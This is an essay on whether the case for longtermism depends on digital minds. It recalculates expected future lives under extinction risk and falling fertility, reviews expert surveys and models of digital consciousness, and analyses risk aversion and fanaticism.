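For a total utilitarian, who cares about adding lives, the case for longtermism doesn't depend on digital minds. Human extinction would lose 10^14 biological lives whether machines or a virus caused it, and AI safety still saves 100 lives per $100 on the restricted estimate. Someone who doesn't care about adding lives may need digital minds for the case to hold.

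The non-utilitarian case for longtermism doesn't always depend on digital minds, because Greaves and MacAskill also describe a future in which a dictator uses advanced AI to stay in power. He could put down every rebellion with an AI police force and hand over to an AI successor that shared his goals. He might also want a great many human followers. Biological people would then live under his regime for as long as it lasted, and improving their lives doesn't require bringing anyone into existence. If only a tenth of AI catastrophes left a large human population living badly, the estimate would drop from 100 lives per $100 to the equivalent of 10, still 400 times better than bednets. Without digital minds, the non-utilitarian case therefore rests on the risk of lasting tyranny over humans, and takeovers that leave no people alive no longer count towards it.

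### A constant risk of extinction

The estimates so far mostly leave out what happens after we avert a catastrophe. David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that a civilisation that survives this century still has to survive the centuries after it. He accepts the total view for the sake of argument and recalculates the totals.

Suppose that the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the first century, a 64% chance of surviving two, and so on. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of centuries:

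0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4

The expected number of future lives is then only four times the number who can live in one century, however long the stars last. Newberry's printed figure for a Milky Way settled by biological people is 10^25 lives per century, which gives an expected total of 4 × 10^25 lives, compared with 10^36 if nothing goes wrong.

| Biological population | No extinction risk | 20% risk per century | 1% risk per century | 0.1% risk per century |
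|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 4 × 10^19 | 10^21 | 10^22 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^28 |

Thorstad's highest rate is in line with the 15% to 20% risk that many longtermists themselves estimate for this century. He also points out that the bottom two rows are very generous, because they treat space as full from the start. Crossing the Milky Way would take about a thousand centuries at close to the speed of light, and a civilisation with a 20% risk per century would have a chance of about 1 in 10^97 of lasting that long. Filling the Solar System would be quicker, but if it took 10,000 years, the chance of getting there would be 2 in 10 billion. The expected number of lives would then fall from 4 × 10^19 to about 8 billion, fewer than live on the Earth in one century.

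Extinction risk of this kind reduces the expected numbers of digital and biological lives by the same proportion, because the extinction would end both. It therefore does not change the efficiency ratio. But it can defeat the reply that enough biological lives remain to support longtermism without digital minds, because it lowers their expected number.

Greaves and MacAskill took their figures for pandemic spending from a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in which one model gave a cost of $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. Global health charities can save a year of life for about $100. Thorstad adds a 20% background risk and assumes that spending now lowers the risk only in this century, which raises the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000. With a 1% background risk, it is still $1,800 to $5,000.

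Spending on AI safety does better. Under Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about what the money achieves, and in a future with only biological people on Earth, it saves 0.04 lives per $100 if the risk per century is 20%, slightly more than bednets. If the risk is a constant 1%, it saves one life per $100, forty times as many as bednets.

A longtermist can also say that Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions don't fit a world with a 20% risk. If AI accounts for half of that risk, and $1 billion still prevents 1% of AI catastrophes, the money reduces the risk by a hundred times as much as they assumed. The figure becomes 4 lives per $100, or 160 times the figure for bednets, even if no one ever leaves the Earth. A high risk therefore makes the future less valuable but may give us more to prevent. Thorstad's correction weakens the case most when the danger comes mainly from sources that the spending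 doesn't reduce.

The other common reply is that we live in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad doubts this and argues that longtermists who think current risk is high can hardly defend their view without it. If the risk stayed constant, it would have to be about 0.01% per century, roughly 2,000 times lower than 20%, to reach even the restricted estimate of 10^14.

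### Whether there would be enough people

Even a safe civilisation might be small. Newberry and Bostrom base their totals on how many people a place could support. Thorstad objects that demographers instead ask how many children people will have.

Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965. In 2022 the figure was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and Brazil, 1.3 in Italy and 1.1 in South Korea. Demographers expect the world's population to peak at no more than 11 or 12 billion by 2100 and then decline. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears found that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born. Even at 1.8 births the total would be about 30 billion.

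AI safety needs about 25 billion future lives to match bednets on Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions. If Geruso and Spears are right, the two are therefore roughly equal, even though this is the strongest of the three comparisons. Many of those births would also happen within the next hundred years, which Greaves and MacAskill count as the near future.

Some people expect fertility to recover, either because groups that have many children could become a larger share of the population or because technology could make it easier to raise children. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling quickly even in the groups where it is highest, and that children often don't copy their parents' family size. Rich countries have had washing machines, disposable nappies and fertility treatment for decades, and their birth rates have kept falling.

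These are good reasons not to expect a recovery soon, but weaker reasons to be nearly certain that none will come in thousands of years, and the expected number of future lives depends on that near-certainty. A 1% chance that the population instead settles at ten billion for a million years adds 10^12 expected lives, which means AI safety spending again saves one life per $100. Thorstad's corrections have a larger effect when combined, however. If the settled population also faces a 1% risk of extinction every century, the same chance adds only 10^10 expected lives, or one life saved per $10,000, and the comparison with bednets is close again.

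Filling space would require a much bigger change in behaviour. Newberry's figure of 2 × 10^19 people in the Solar System is two billion times a population of ten billion. If two children per woman keeps a population steady, as Thorstad supposes, an average of 2.5 would produce that increase in about 96 generations, or some 2,900 years. An average of 1.66 would reduce ten billion people to a million in about 1,500 years. A lasting difference of less than one child per woman therefore separates a full Solar System from a nearly empty Earth. It is physically possible for people to have the extra child, but no rich country today gives much reason to expect it.

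### Populations built to grow

Thorstad leaves digital lives out of these calculations, partly because their numbers might follow very different rules. Near the end of his paper, he suggests that digital minds have an advantage that may matter at least as much as their efficiency. People could program digital populations to value expansion, which would make them far more likely than human populations to reach a meaningful share of their maximum size.

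The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared two ways of spending a million dollars. One would provide 10,000 years of healthy life now. The other would make humanity more likely to survive the next thousand years, after which it would spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light. In Tarsney's model, the second option is better if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century.

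Thorstad thinks human settlers would instead raise families on each new planet and move on only when it became crowded. If that took a thousand years and the next star was five light-years away, humanity would spread at one two-hundredth of the speed of light. The risk would then have to be below about 0.15% per century. At 1.3%, which was low enough before, helping people now would be five hundred times better.

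A population of digital settlers could grow as fast as computers could be built to run it, because programs can copy themselves and nobody would have to want children. A longtermist who hopes for a full galaxy therefore has two uses for digital minds, as its inhabitants and as the reason it fills up. If digital beings can't be conscious, she loses those lives and also the likeliest way of getting large numbers of anyone into space. The earlier figure of 5 × 10^40 biological lives in the Milky Way is the number the resources could support, so she would have to multiply it by the probability that human families choose to use those resources.

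Machines that feel nothing might still recover some of this loss by mining asteroids, building habitats and flying the ships, so that settlers found homes waiting for them. That would shorten Thorstad's thousand years. But the machines wouldn't supply the settlers unless they also gestated and raised children, and it is unclear why a civilisation whose members chose small families would have them do so.

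Thorstad concludes from the advantage of digital populations that anyone who takes the value of enormous numbers seriously may want to put the development and safety of digital minds ahead of the safety and well-being of future humans. He leaves readers to judge this uncomfortable conclusion. People who aren't sure that digital minds are conscious have reason to be cautious about it, because the beings that would spread most readily are the ones whose value is in doubt.

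### Which versions need digital minds

The basic claim that improving the far future is a key moral priority does not depend on digital minds. Belfield's figure of trillions of people on Earth is enough to support it, and anyone who cares about their descendants' welfare can accept it without a theory of consciousness.

Strong longtermism doesn't require digital minds when it relies on AI safety and the total view. If Greaves and MacAskill are right about how much spending on AI safety achieves, it requires about 25 billion future lives, so an estimate of 10^14 leaves a large margin. That margin disappears if humanity remains in great danger from other causes or has too few children, and then a longtermist has reason to count digital minds again. The case for pandemic preparedness or asteroid detection requires a longer or larger future. That future could be biological, but Thorstad's arguments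 make it much less likely without digital populations.

Strong longtermists who reject the total view can still worry about permanent tyranny over human beings. But they can claim that a machine takeover would leave a vast population living badly only if the machines are moral patients.

The version of longtermism that Torres attacks, which makes it our overriding task to fill the universe with as many happy people as possible, depends most on digital minds. Starlight could feed an enormous number of biological people, but nothing we know about human families suggests that so many would be born. Disproving digital consciousness wouldn't answer Torres's complaint about the poor, though. If there will be 10^18 future people, none of them digital, helping one in a million of them means helping a trillion, more than the 1.3 billion people now in poverty. With 10^14 future people, it means helping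 only 100 million.

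## How probable experts think digital consciousness is, and what could settle it

A longtermist who counts digital lives needs a value for p, her credence that digital beings would be conscious. Researchers have tried to estimate p by surveying experts and by building a statistical model that weighs rival theories. Their figures run from 2% to 90%, largely because they asked different questions about different beings.

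### The 2025 survey of 67 experts

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. Eighteen researched digital minds, 18 worked on AI research and policy, 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics, and seven were professional forecasters. Four claimed no specific expertise.

Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, so a program that talked like a person but felt nothing would not count. They also asked participants to ignore systems whose capacity for welfare fell well below a typical human's. The median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, 73% that someone will ever create one, 65% that this happens by 2100, and 20% that it happens by 2030.

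They asked separately about brain simulations, which include emulations of whole human or animal brains. The table gives the median answers, which need not add up to 100%.

| Kind of system | Could have experiences in principle | Will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulations | 88% | 15% |
| Machine-learning systems, such as language models | 70% | 50% |
| Other systems, such as quantum computers or brain-like chips | 85% | 10% |
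| No digital mind will ever exist | – | 20% |

The 88% comes closest to a value of p for Bostrom's 10^58 lives, since those are emulated lives. The mean was lower, at 81%, because a minority gave much lower answers. Few participants expected the first digital mind to be an emulation, but that was mostly a forecast about engineering. Companies are investing heavily in machine learning, whereas attempts to simulate brains, such as parts of Europe's Human Brain Project, fell short of their goals. One participant realised while answering that they had probably considered only machine-learning systems when estimating whether digital minds were possible, and that emulations should raise the estimate.

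The respondents took the subject seriously enough to spend about an hour answering. Caviola and Saad recruited them through digital minds research groups, academic networks and AI policy organisations, and most reported some connection to effective altruism, the forum LessWrong or AI safety. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. They add that the link between studying digital minds and finding them plausible may not reflect bias, because people who study the arguments for longer may become convinced by good ones.

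The answers varied with the participants' backgrounds. Digital minds researchers and AI specialists put the chance of a digital mind by 2040 at about 50%, philosophers and other academics at 35%, and forecasters at 15%. But there were only seven forecasters, too few to support a firm conclusion, and they may have doubted the 2040 date more than the possibility of digital minds. A larger survey gives some reassurance. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers when AI systems might have subjective experience, and the median estimate was a 70% chance by 2100. However, few of these researchers study consciousness.

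### Philosophers and consciousness researchers

Philosophers in general are more divided. Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post about the findings, the 2020 survey reached a wider group than their 2009 one, which went to all regular faculty at leading philosophy departments. Interest in digital minds therefore had much less influence on who took part.

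More than a thousand philosophers answered questions about AI. 80,000 Hours reports that fewer than 1% thought some AI systems of the time were conscious, about 3% leaned that way, and 82% rejected the idea or leaned against it. For future AI systems, 39% accepted or leaned towards consciousness, about 27% rejected it or leaned against it, and the remaining third took neither side. Caviola and Saad note that functionalism was the most popular view of consciousness among philosophers of mind, though only 36% accepted or leaned towards it.

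If we leave out the undecided third, 59% of the philosophers were in favour (39 ÷ (39 + 27)). This is a share of philosophers rather than an average probability, since someone who leaned towards consciousness might have thought it 55% or 99% likely. Still, it suggests that the profession is less confident than the 67 experts. Pablo's *PhilPapers survey mini-series* (2019), on the forecasting site Metaculus, had invited users to predict the result. The 59 who took part expected about 53% of philosophers to favour conscious AI, 14 points above the actual 39%.

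One of PhilPapers' *Survey questions* is whether a person whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation survives or dies. Someone who answers "death" may still think the upload is conscious, but as a new person who resembles the one who died, so the answers don't directly measure belief in conscious emulations. *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), a blog post on the results, reports a weak positive correlation between belief in surviving an upload and belief in conscious AI.

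Scientists who study consciousness seem more favourable. In a survey of 166 attendees at the annual conference of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, 67% said that machines, "e.g. robots", definitely or probably could have consciousness, now or in the future. But Seth and Godfrey-Smith could agree with this, since they doubt only that ordinary computers could be conscious. The 67% may therefore include many people who would not count any of the 10^58 emulated lives as conscious.

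### From possible minds to typical minds

Digital minds are possible in principle if even one program could be conscious, however much computation it needs. An expert might be certain that a simulation of a brain is conscious if and only if it tracks every atom. She would then be 100% confident that digital minds are possible. But a future civilisation would have little reason to run programs that need so much computation. If nearly all its digital beings were simpler programs, she should think that nearly all of them would feel nothing, so her p for a typical digital being would be close to zero.

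The forecasts of when someone will create a digital mind, by contrast, can understate p. Many of Caviola and Saad's participants lowered their estimates because a catastrophe might come first, and some mentioned regulation or a deliberate decision not to build such minds. Someone who was sure that emulations would be conscious, but feared that humanity would soon die out, would give a low probability for 2100, so for her 65% might be far below p.

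Chalmers argues that a faithful emulation would be conscious, but he is much less sure about language models. According to *Digital Minds*, by Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, he suggested in 2023 a probability of around 5–10% that current models were conscious, rising to at least 25% for the systems of the following decade. A longtermist therefore needs one value of p for emulations and another for designed minds, and some idea of which would be more common.

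The term "digital mind" can also mislead. Shiller (2026, *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*) expects that there could be billions of them by 2050. He counts AI systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, and deliberately leaves open whether they have experiences. By Caviola and Saad's definition, possibly none of these systems would be digital minds.

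### Weighing thirteen theories at once

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has tried to calculate a probability instead of asking for one. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*. They start by giving every system a one-in-six probability of being conscious, then consider 206 possible indicators. These include whether the system is made of carbon compounds, whether it represents itself, and how well it solves abstract visual puzzles. Experts estimate how likely the system is to have each one.

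The model then evaluates this evidence under 13 views of consciousness. Some are scientific theories, such as integrated information theory. Others are looser ideas, for example that a system is probably conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person. Each view implies how much more common a feature would be in conscious systems than in unconscious ones, and the model multiplies the odds that the system is conscious by this likelihood ratio. A feature that conscious systems usually have and others rarely do might multiply the odds by about 6.7 if present and 0.3 if absent. Finally, the model averages the 13 resulting probabilities, giving more weight to the views that a panel of 13 consciousness experts found more plausible.

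| System | Approximate likelihood ratio for all the evidence | Probability of consciousness, starting from one in six |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 28 | 85% |
| Chickens | 4.6 | 49% |
| Language models of 2024 | 0.43 | 8% |
| ELIZA, a scripted chatbot from the 1960s | 0.05 | 0.6% |

The 8% for language models depends heavily on the starting point. A probability of one in six means odds of 1 to 5, so:

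(1 ÷ 5) × 0.43 = 0.086, which is a probability of about 8%

If we start from even odds, the same ratio gives about 30%, and if we start from 90%, it gives nearly 80%. These figures are approximate because the model updates each view separately before averaging. Shiller and colleagues write that it would be a mistake to conclude that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious. They chose one in six as the starting probability partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see. They tentatively endorse the comparisons instead, such as that the evidence counts against consciousness in language models, but much less strongly than in ELIZA.

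The choice of theory matters as much as the starting point. For language models, the median result was 2% on the views that emphasise electromagnetic fields or similarity to living things, and 57% on the view that emphasises complex thinking. The data are also limited. Sixteen experts assessed language models, but only six completed the assessment, and two assessed chickens. Shiller and colleagues filled in the answers for humans and ELIZA themselves.

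Shiller and colleagues test the model by checking whether its results for familiar systems look sensible, because nobody can observe another being's consciousness to verify the results directly. The 85% for humans seems low, but they deliberately left out of the model the best evidence we have, which is each person's direct knowledge of being conscious.

They have not yet applied the model to emulations, and they expect that it may be difficult to find enough experts to judge less familiar systems. We can still roughly guess the result. An emulated person would have the same memories, preferences and self-image as the original, but no carbon compounds or living cells. On views that emphasise organisation, the emulation would be nearly as likely to be conscious as a human, and on views that emphasise biology, it would be much less likely. The average would then mostly reflect how plausible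 the experts found each view to begin with, so the calculation would add little to a survey of their opinions.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) proposes a Bayesian framework that makes this dependence explicit. It groups theories by the level of organisation they consider sufficient for consciousness, and treats an indicator as evidence only on the assumption that a particular level is the critical one. This suits emulations because an emulation copies a brain down to some level of detail and leaves out everything below it. People who disagree about whether it is conscious mostly disagree about whether anything below that level matters.

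### Whether any test could tell two emulations apart

Suppose Godfrey-Smith is right, and engineers run two emulations of the same woman, one on special hardware with physical rhythms like a brain's and the other on an ordinary computer. Only the first is conscious. But both programs carry out the same steps, so both say yes when asked whether a burn hurts.

An unconscious emulation is exactly as likely as a conscious one to answer "yes" when asked whether it is conscious. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the answer is no evidence either way. Someone who starts with a credence of 30% that emulations are conscious should still have a credence of 30%, however many questions they ask one and however long they know it.

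What a designed mind says about itself is also weak evidence of consciousness, because language models learn from human writing and can imitate people who describe their feelings. Researchers can partly get around this by looking inside the system. Mogensen and colleagues favour the method Butlin and others proposed in 2023, of checking a system's architecture, training and processing for properties that scientific theories associate with consciousness. Better tools for interpreting AI systems could make these checks more reliable.

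Looking inside an emulation would tell us much less, because its builders already know that they copied the brain's organisation. Functionalists and biological naturalists can agree about every step the program takes and still disagree about whether it feels anything.

Replacing part of a volunteer's brain with chips would not settle whether digital minds can be conscious. Suppose surgeons replaced the part that handles vision, put the neurons back a week later and asked her what the week was like. If the chips did everything the neurons did, they would also have sent the same signals to the parts of her brain that store memories, so she would remember a week of vivid colours whether or not she had seen any. If she reported something odd, that would show only that the chips had failed to do the neurons' job.

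A count of worthwhile lives also depends on whether the experiences are good. Mogensen and colleagues point out that many theories provide indicators of consciousness, but few are developed enough to provide indicators of pleasure or pain that would apply to a computer. Caviola and Saad asked participants to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system. Participants disagreed about whether digital minds' lives would be good overall, leaning slightly towards yes.

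### The agnostic position

Agnostics about digital consciousness think we can't know whether digital beings are conscious, and perhaps never will. Everything we know about consciousness comes from living creatures, in which the right organisation and living tissue always occur together. If scientists found that people are conscious exactly when a certain pattern of activity spreads through their brains, functionalists would attribute consciousness to the pattern, and biological naturalists to the living cells that produced it. To test which explanation is right, we would need a being with the organisation but without the tissue, such as an emulation, but we have no independent way to find out whether an emulation is conscious.

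*From cacophony to hierarchy* argues more modestly that nobody can answer the question with certainty in the current state of the science. 80,000 Hours thinks it is too pessimistic to consider such questions entirely intractable, as some people do, because other scientific and philosophical problems once looked just as hopeless. *The state of AI consciousness research* surveys experiments on existing AI systems. These experiments are based on the premise that familiar methods from cognitive science can narrow the range of plausible answers, even if researchers haven't solved the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain why any physical process comes with experience at all.

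The agnostic has a strong case that no test would be decisive, but a weaker case that we can't make gradual progress. Scientists often accept theories about things they can't observe because those theories explain what they can observe. If a theory about how the brain shares information could explain why anaesthetics work, why we are unaware of most of what our brains do, and why pain is hard to ignore, all without mentioning metabolism, living tissue would look more like an incidental feature of conscious beings. If the best explanations kept relying on how cells stay alive, Seth's view would look more plausible. Neither result would prove anything about emulations, but either should change a reasonable person's p.

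Agnosticism also doesn't tell a longtermist what number to use. A credence of 50% isn't neutral, because it comes from giving equal weight to two possibilities, that organisation is enough for consciousness and that it isn't. Someone who divided her credence equally among thirteen theories would get a different answer, one that depended on how many of them allowed for conscious computers. The surveys do give her a reason to avoid extreme values, since a p of one in a million or 99.9% would be hard to justify when so many informed people disagree. They give her much less help in choosing between 30% and 80%.

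### What brain science could show about living tissue

Experiments can show which physical features of the brain affect what people perceive, remember and say. If researchers disrupted the brain's slow rhythms without directly affecting anything else, and people then reported that colours looked dull, an emulation would have to include those rhythms. Each emulation might then need more computing power than Bostrom assumed, which would lower his total.

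But any feature that changes what people report also changes what their brains do, and a programmer can in principle simulate it. Experiments of this kind can't show whether a simulated rhythm would contribute to experience as a real one does, which is the point on which Godfrey-Smith and the functionalists disagree. Mogensen and colleagues want more research on whether consciousness is feasible outside living systems. They know of no strong argument that the barriers to consciousness in near-term AI are more likely to be biological than to be something else, such as the way computers integrate information.

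Funding for the science of consciousness is growing. *Digital minds in 2025*, a review of the year, reports that the Astera Institute plans to spend over $600 million in the next decade on research, led by Doris Tsao, into how the brain produces conscious experience, cognition and intelligent behaviour. Mogensen and colleagues think that major advances would be valuable but will probably come too late to prevent confusion about AI in the coming years. Longtermists can wait longer for an answer, because the civilisations in their estimates would have thousands of years to study the question before filling a galaxy with digital beings.

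If a brain emulation that tracked only neurons and their connections behaved just like a particular person, it would be much harder to argue that a brain's organisation depends on chemistry that no computer could reproduce. Such an emulation is still a long way off. The newsletter *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution* reports that in 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross announced that the company Eon Systems had put an emulation of a fly's brain into a virtual environment and observed several behaviours. Producing some fly-like behaviour is much easier than matching an individual fly, and there is no agreement about whether insects are conscious. Even a perfect human emulation would not help settle the dispute over simulated rhythms.

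Mogensen and colleagues suggest that engineers might avoid some of the uncertainty by building systems that have either all of the proposed indicators of consciousness or none of them. A cautious civilisation could build the minds it hoped would have good lives with physical feedback loops, brain-like rhythms and bodies that maintain themselves. These minds would then be conscious according to more theories, but like Seth's living machines they would probably need much more energy than emulations, so there could be far fewer of them.

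## How a probability of digital consciousness changes the expected number of lives

Someone unsure whether digital beings would be conscious can multiply the number of digital lives by p, her credence that they would have experiences, instead of counting all of them or none. She would treat any other uncertain benefit the same way. With this method, moderate doubt reduces the total surprisingly little.

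### The formula

The formula adds p to the rule that Newberry uses to combine the two kinds of life. B is the number of lives there would be if biological people had all the resources, s is the share of resources that goes to digital beings instead, and k is the efficiency ratio:

expected lives = B × [(1 − s) + p × s × k]

Newberry's model has no term for the probability that digital minds are conscious, so a reader who doubts that they are can only enter a smaller share of resources for digital people. The resulting total is too high if humanity would build the digital beings anyway, because they would use the same resources whether or not they were conscious.

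The table uses k = 10^4, the ratio that follows from Newberry's assumptions once his Milky Way error is corrected, and divides the resources equally, so s = 0.5. The third column gives the formula's result for a Solar System that could hold 5 × 10^26 biological lives.

| Credence p | Expected lives as a multiple of B | Expected lives in the Solar System | Digital share of expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
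| 1 | 5,000.5 | 2.5 × 10^30 | 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 500.5 | 2.5 × 10^29 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 0% |

The expected number of lives is one order of magnitude lower for someone who gives digital consciousness a 10% chance than for someone who is certain of it, and two orders lower at 1%. The median expert gave brain simulations an 88% chance of being conscious, which would lower the number by only 12%. For someone certain that digital beings would not be conscious, the number falls by a factor of 10,000 if humanity builds them anyway, and by a factor of 5,000, or nearly four orders of magnitude, if it gives their resources to biological people.

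In the table, the digital half of the resources produces as many expected lives as the biological half when p is 0.0001, which is 1 ÷ k. A civilisation deciding where to put its next unit of resources faces the same threshold. Moving the resources that support one biological life to digital beings loses that life and gains p × k expected digital lives, so the move raises the expected total whenever p is greater than 1 ÷ k. If k were as low as 5, p would have to exceed 20%. If k were 2.5 million, the figure that follows from Bostrom's efficient computers, p would only have to exceed one in 2.5 million.

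The share s may depend on whether digital beings are conscious. A civilisation that could tell would presumably build many of them if they had good lives and few if they felt nothing. The s that multiplies p × k should therefore be the share that digital beings would receive if they were conscious, and the s in (1 − s) should be the average share across both cases.

The value of k may also depend on which theory is true. Suppose a longtermist assigns a 20% probability to the view that an emulation of neurons would be conscious, and 30% to the view that only a simulation of every atom would be. Atom-by-atom simulations would add almost nothing to the number of lives, so she should multiply the large value of k by 20% rather than the combined 50%. Using 50% would make her total two and a half times too high, which is a small error by the standards of these estimates.

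### Bostrom's 1% and Newberry's sceptic

Bostrom discounted his own estimate in a similar way in 2013. He supposed that his figure of 10^52 future lives had only a 1% chance of being correct, and asked what it would be worth to reduce existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20:

0.01 × 10^52 lives × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives

Bostrom gave the expected value as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. A reader who couldn't reproduce this figure asked for help in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *help me understand this expected value calculation*. Another reader confirmed that the product is 10^30, so Bostrom had understated his result by a factor of ten billion.

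His 1% allows for everything that might be wrong with the estimate, including the number of stars humanity reaches and the efficiency of its computers, so a longtermist who used it for consciousness alone would still have to discount for the rest. Even without digital lives, the same reduction in risk is worth a trillion lives, because Bostrom's biological estimate that year was 10^32 lives and 10^32 × 10^-20 is 10^12. Giving the digital figure a 1% chance raises that to 10^30 lives.

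Much of that gap comes from the low estimate for biological life, which assumes that nearly all starlight goes unused. A year later, Bostrom estimated that artificial habitats might support 10^43 biological lives. On that estimate, the tiny reduction in risk would save 10^23 lives even if no digital being were ever conscious.

The formula also gives a different total from the one Newberry prints for his very cautious reader, who gives humanity a one in 10,000 chance of filling the Solar System and digital people a trillionth of the resources. He prints 10^28 expected lives, but calculating it by hand gives about 10^23, of which only 0.1% are digital.

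Newberry's own text supports the smaller number. He says that even a one in a million chance of filling the Solar System is worth 10^21 lives, so a chance a hundred times greater should be worth 10^23. Reaching 10^28 would require either the printed share with a k of 10^17 instead of 10^9, or the printed k with a share of one in 10,000.

If 10^28 were right, all but one in 100,000 of this reader's expected lives would be digital, and she would lose them if she came to believe that computers can't be conscious. According to the hand calculation, she would lose only a tenth of a percent of her expected lives. A reader this sceptical can therefore expect 10^23 lives whatever she believes about digital consciousness, though that is a tenth of the 10^24 that Greaves and MacAskill consider the lowest reasonable estimate.

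Estimating the share at a trillionth also requires much more confidence than it seems to. The share is an average over all the ways the future could go, so anyone who gives even a one in a million chance to a future in which digital beings receive everything is estimating a share of at least a millionth. With k at 10^9, that alone would raise the total from 10^23 to 10^26.

### All of them or none

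The formula gives an average, which doesn't show how likely it is that no digital beings are conscious. Whether running the right program is enough for experience is a single question, and the answer applies to every emulation on an ordinary computer. If there are 10^30 such emulations, a longtermist with a credence of 10% should expect either all of them to be conscious or none, with a 90% chance of none. The average would be the same if each had an independent 10% chance of being conscious, but then almost exactly 10^29 of them would be.

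The expected total is the same in both cases. With k at 10^4 and resources divided equally, it is 500.5 × B, as in the table. But if either all of the emulations are conscious or none are, there is a 10% chance that the total is about 5,000 × B and a 90% chance that it is half of B.

Someone who cares only about the expected number of lives would want digital beings to have all the resources even if her credence that they are conscious were 0.1%. At that credence, p × k would be 10, so the expected number of lives would be ten times that of a purely biological future. She would also think it 99.9% likely that the universe would contain no conscious beings. Many people would find this choice reckless, and they could reasonably prefer a smaller expected total with a smaller chance of zero.

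How much smaller depends on how much she dislikes risk. Suppose she thinks that each tenfold increase in the number of conscious lives is equally good, so that going from 10^20 to 10^21 matters as much as going from 10^30 to 10^31. She would then choose s to maximise:

p × log[(1 − s) + s × k] + (1 − p) × log(1 − s)

The best choice is s = p − (1 − p) ÷ (k − 1), which is almost exactly p when k is large. With a credence of 10%, she would give digital beings about 10% of the resources and keep the rest for biological people. Her expected total would be about 100 × B, compared with 1,000 × B if she gave digital beings everything, but she would be sure of at least 0.9 × B.

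Milder risk aversion reduces the expected number of lives by much less. Reserving 1% of resources for biological people gives up only 1% of the expected digital lives, and it guarantees a hundredth of B even if the digital beings turn out not to be conscious.

A civilisation could also try to find out whether digital beings are conscious before it divided the resources. If it succeeded, it would give everything to digital beings if they were conscious and everything to biological people if they weren't. With p at 10% and k at 10^4, this would raise the expected total from 1,000 × B to 1,000.9 × B, which would hardly matter to someone who cares only about the expected total. It would also raise the worst outcome from nothing to B. Knowing the answer raises the expected total by a larger proportion when p × k is close to 1. With k at 5 and p at 20%, for example, the expected total would rise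 from B to 1.8 × B.

Greaves and MacAskill think that risk aversion strengthens the case for longtermism, because the projects they recommend reduce the chance of catastrophe. But risk aversion also reduces the importance of the largest futures, which are the digital ones. About 10^11 people have lived so far. On the scale where each tenfold increase is equally good, surviving to reach 10^14 lives is worth three steps, and surviving to reach 10^58 is worth 47. If digital lives have a 10% chance of counting, and 10^14 biological lives remain if they don't, survival is worth:

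0.1 × 47 + 0.9 × 3 = 7.4 steps

Denying digital consciousness would reduce this to 3 steps. For someone this averse to risk, the dispute changes the value of survival by a factor of about 2.5, while it changes the expected number of lives by a factor of 10^43. Aversion this strong can also favour bednets over reducing extinction risk, because an extra life counts most in futures where humanity dies out soon and few people ever live.

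### Ignoring very small probabilities

Greaves and MacAskill ask the reader to choose between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand who could have been saved will die. In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that we should accept such gambles if the prize is large enough. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, defines it as the claim that, however good an outcome is, a tiny chance of something vastly better is preferable.

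Someone who rejects fanaticism might ignore probabilities below some threshold. Doing so would not affect a 10% credence that digital beings are conscious, because any plausible threshold would be much lower. It could still undermine the argument for longtermism, because the chance that a particular donation prevents extinction is far smaller and might fall below the threshold.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2020), an early version of the paper in which he compares two ways of spending a million dollars, Tarsney supposes that all of humanity's work over a thousand years could raise the chance of surviving those years by one percentage point. Five billion people each working 2,000 hours a year would work 10^16 hours in that time. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of the total, so it would raise the chance of survival by 2 × 10^-14, or one in 50 trillion.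 Tarsney considers this estimate far too pessimistic and uses it to set a hard test for longtermism.

Tarsney compares spending a million dollars on reducing existential risk with giving it to people in extreme poverty, which he values at 3,000 years of healthy life. If there is a 0.1% chance that humanity ever settles other stars, each star would support 300 million people, and each year brings a one in a thousand chance of an event that cancels the benefit, then reducing existential risk is worth about 0.00004 times as much as giving the cash. Tarsney then adds a one in a million credence that each star would instead power 10^25 happy simulated minds, which raises the value of reducing risk to nearly four million times that of the cash.

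A one in a million credence in digital minds therefore increases the value of the longtermist option by eleven orders of magnitude, but nearly all of this value depends on several unlikely things happening together:

2 × 10^-14 × 0.001 × 0.000001 = 2 × 10^-23

Raising one's credence in the simulated minds from one in a million to one in ten would raise the combined chance to only 2 × 10^-18. A rule that ignored such small chances would exclude the gamble at either credence, mainly because the effect of the money is so small.

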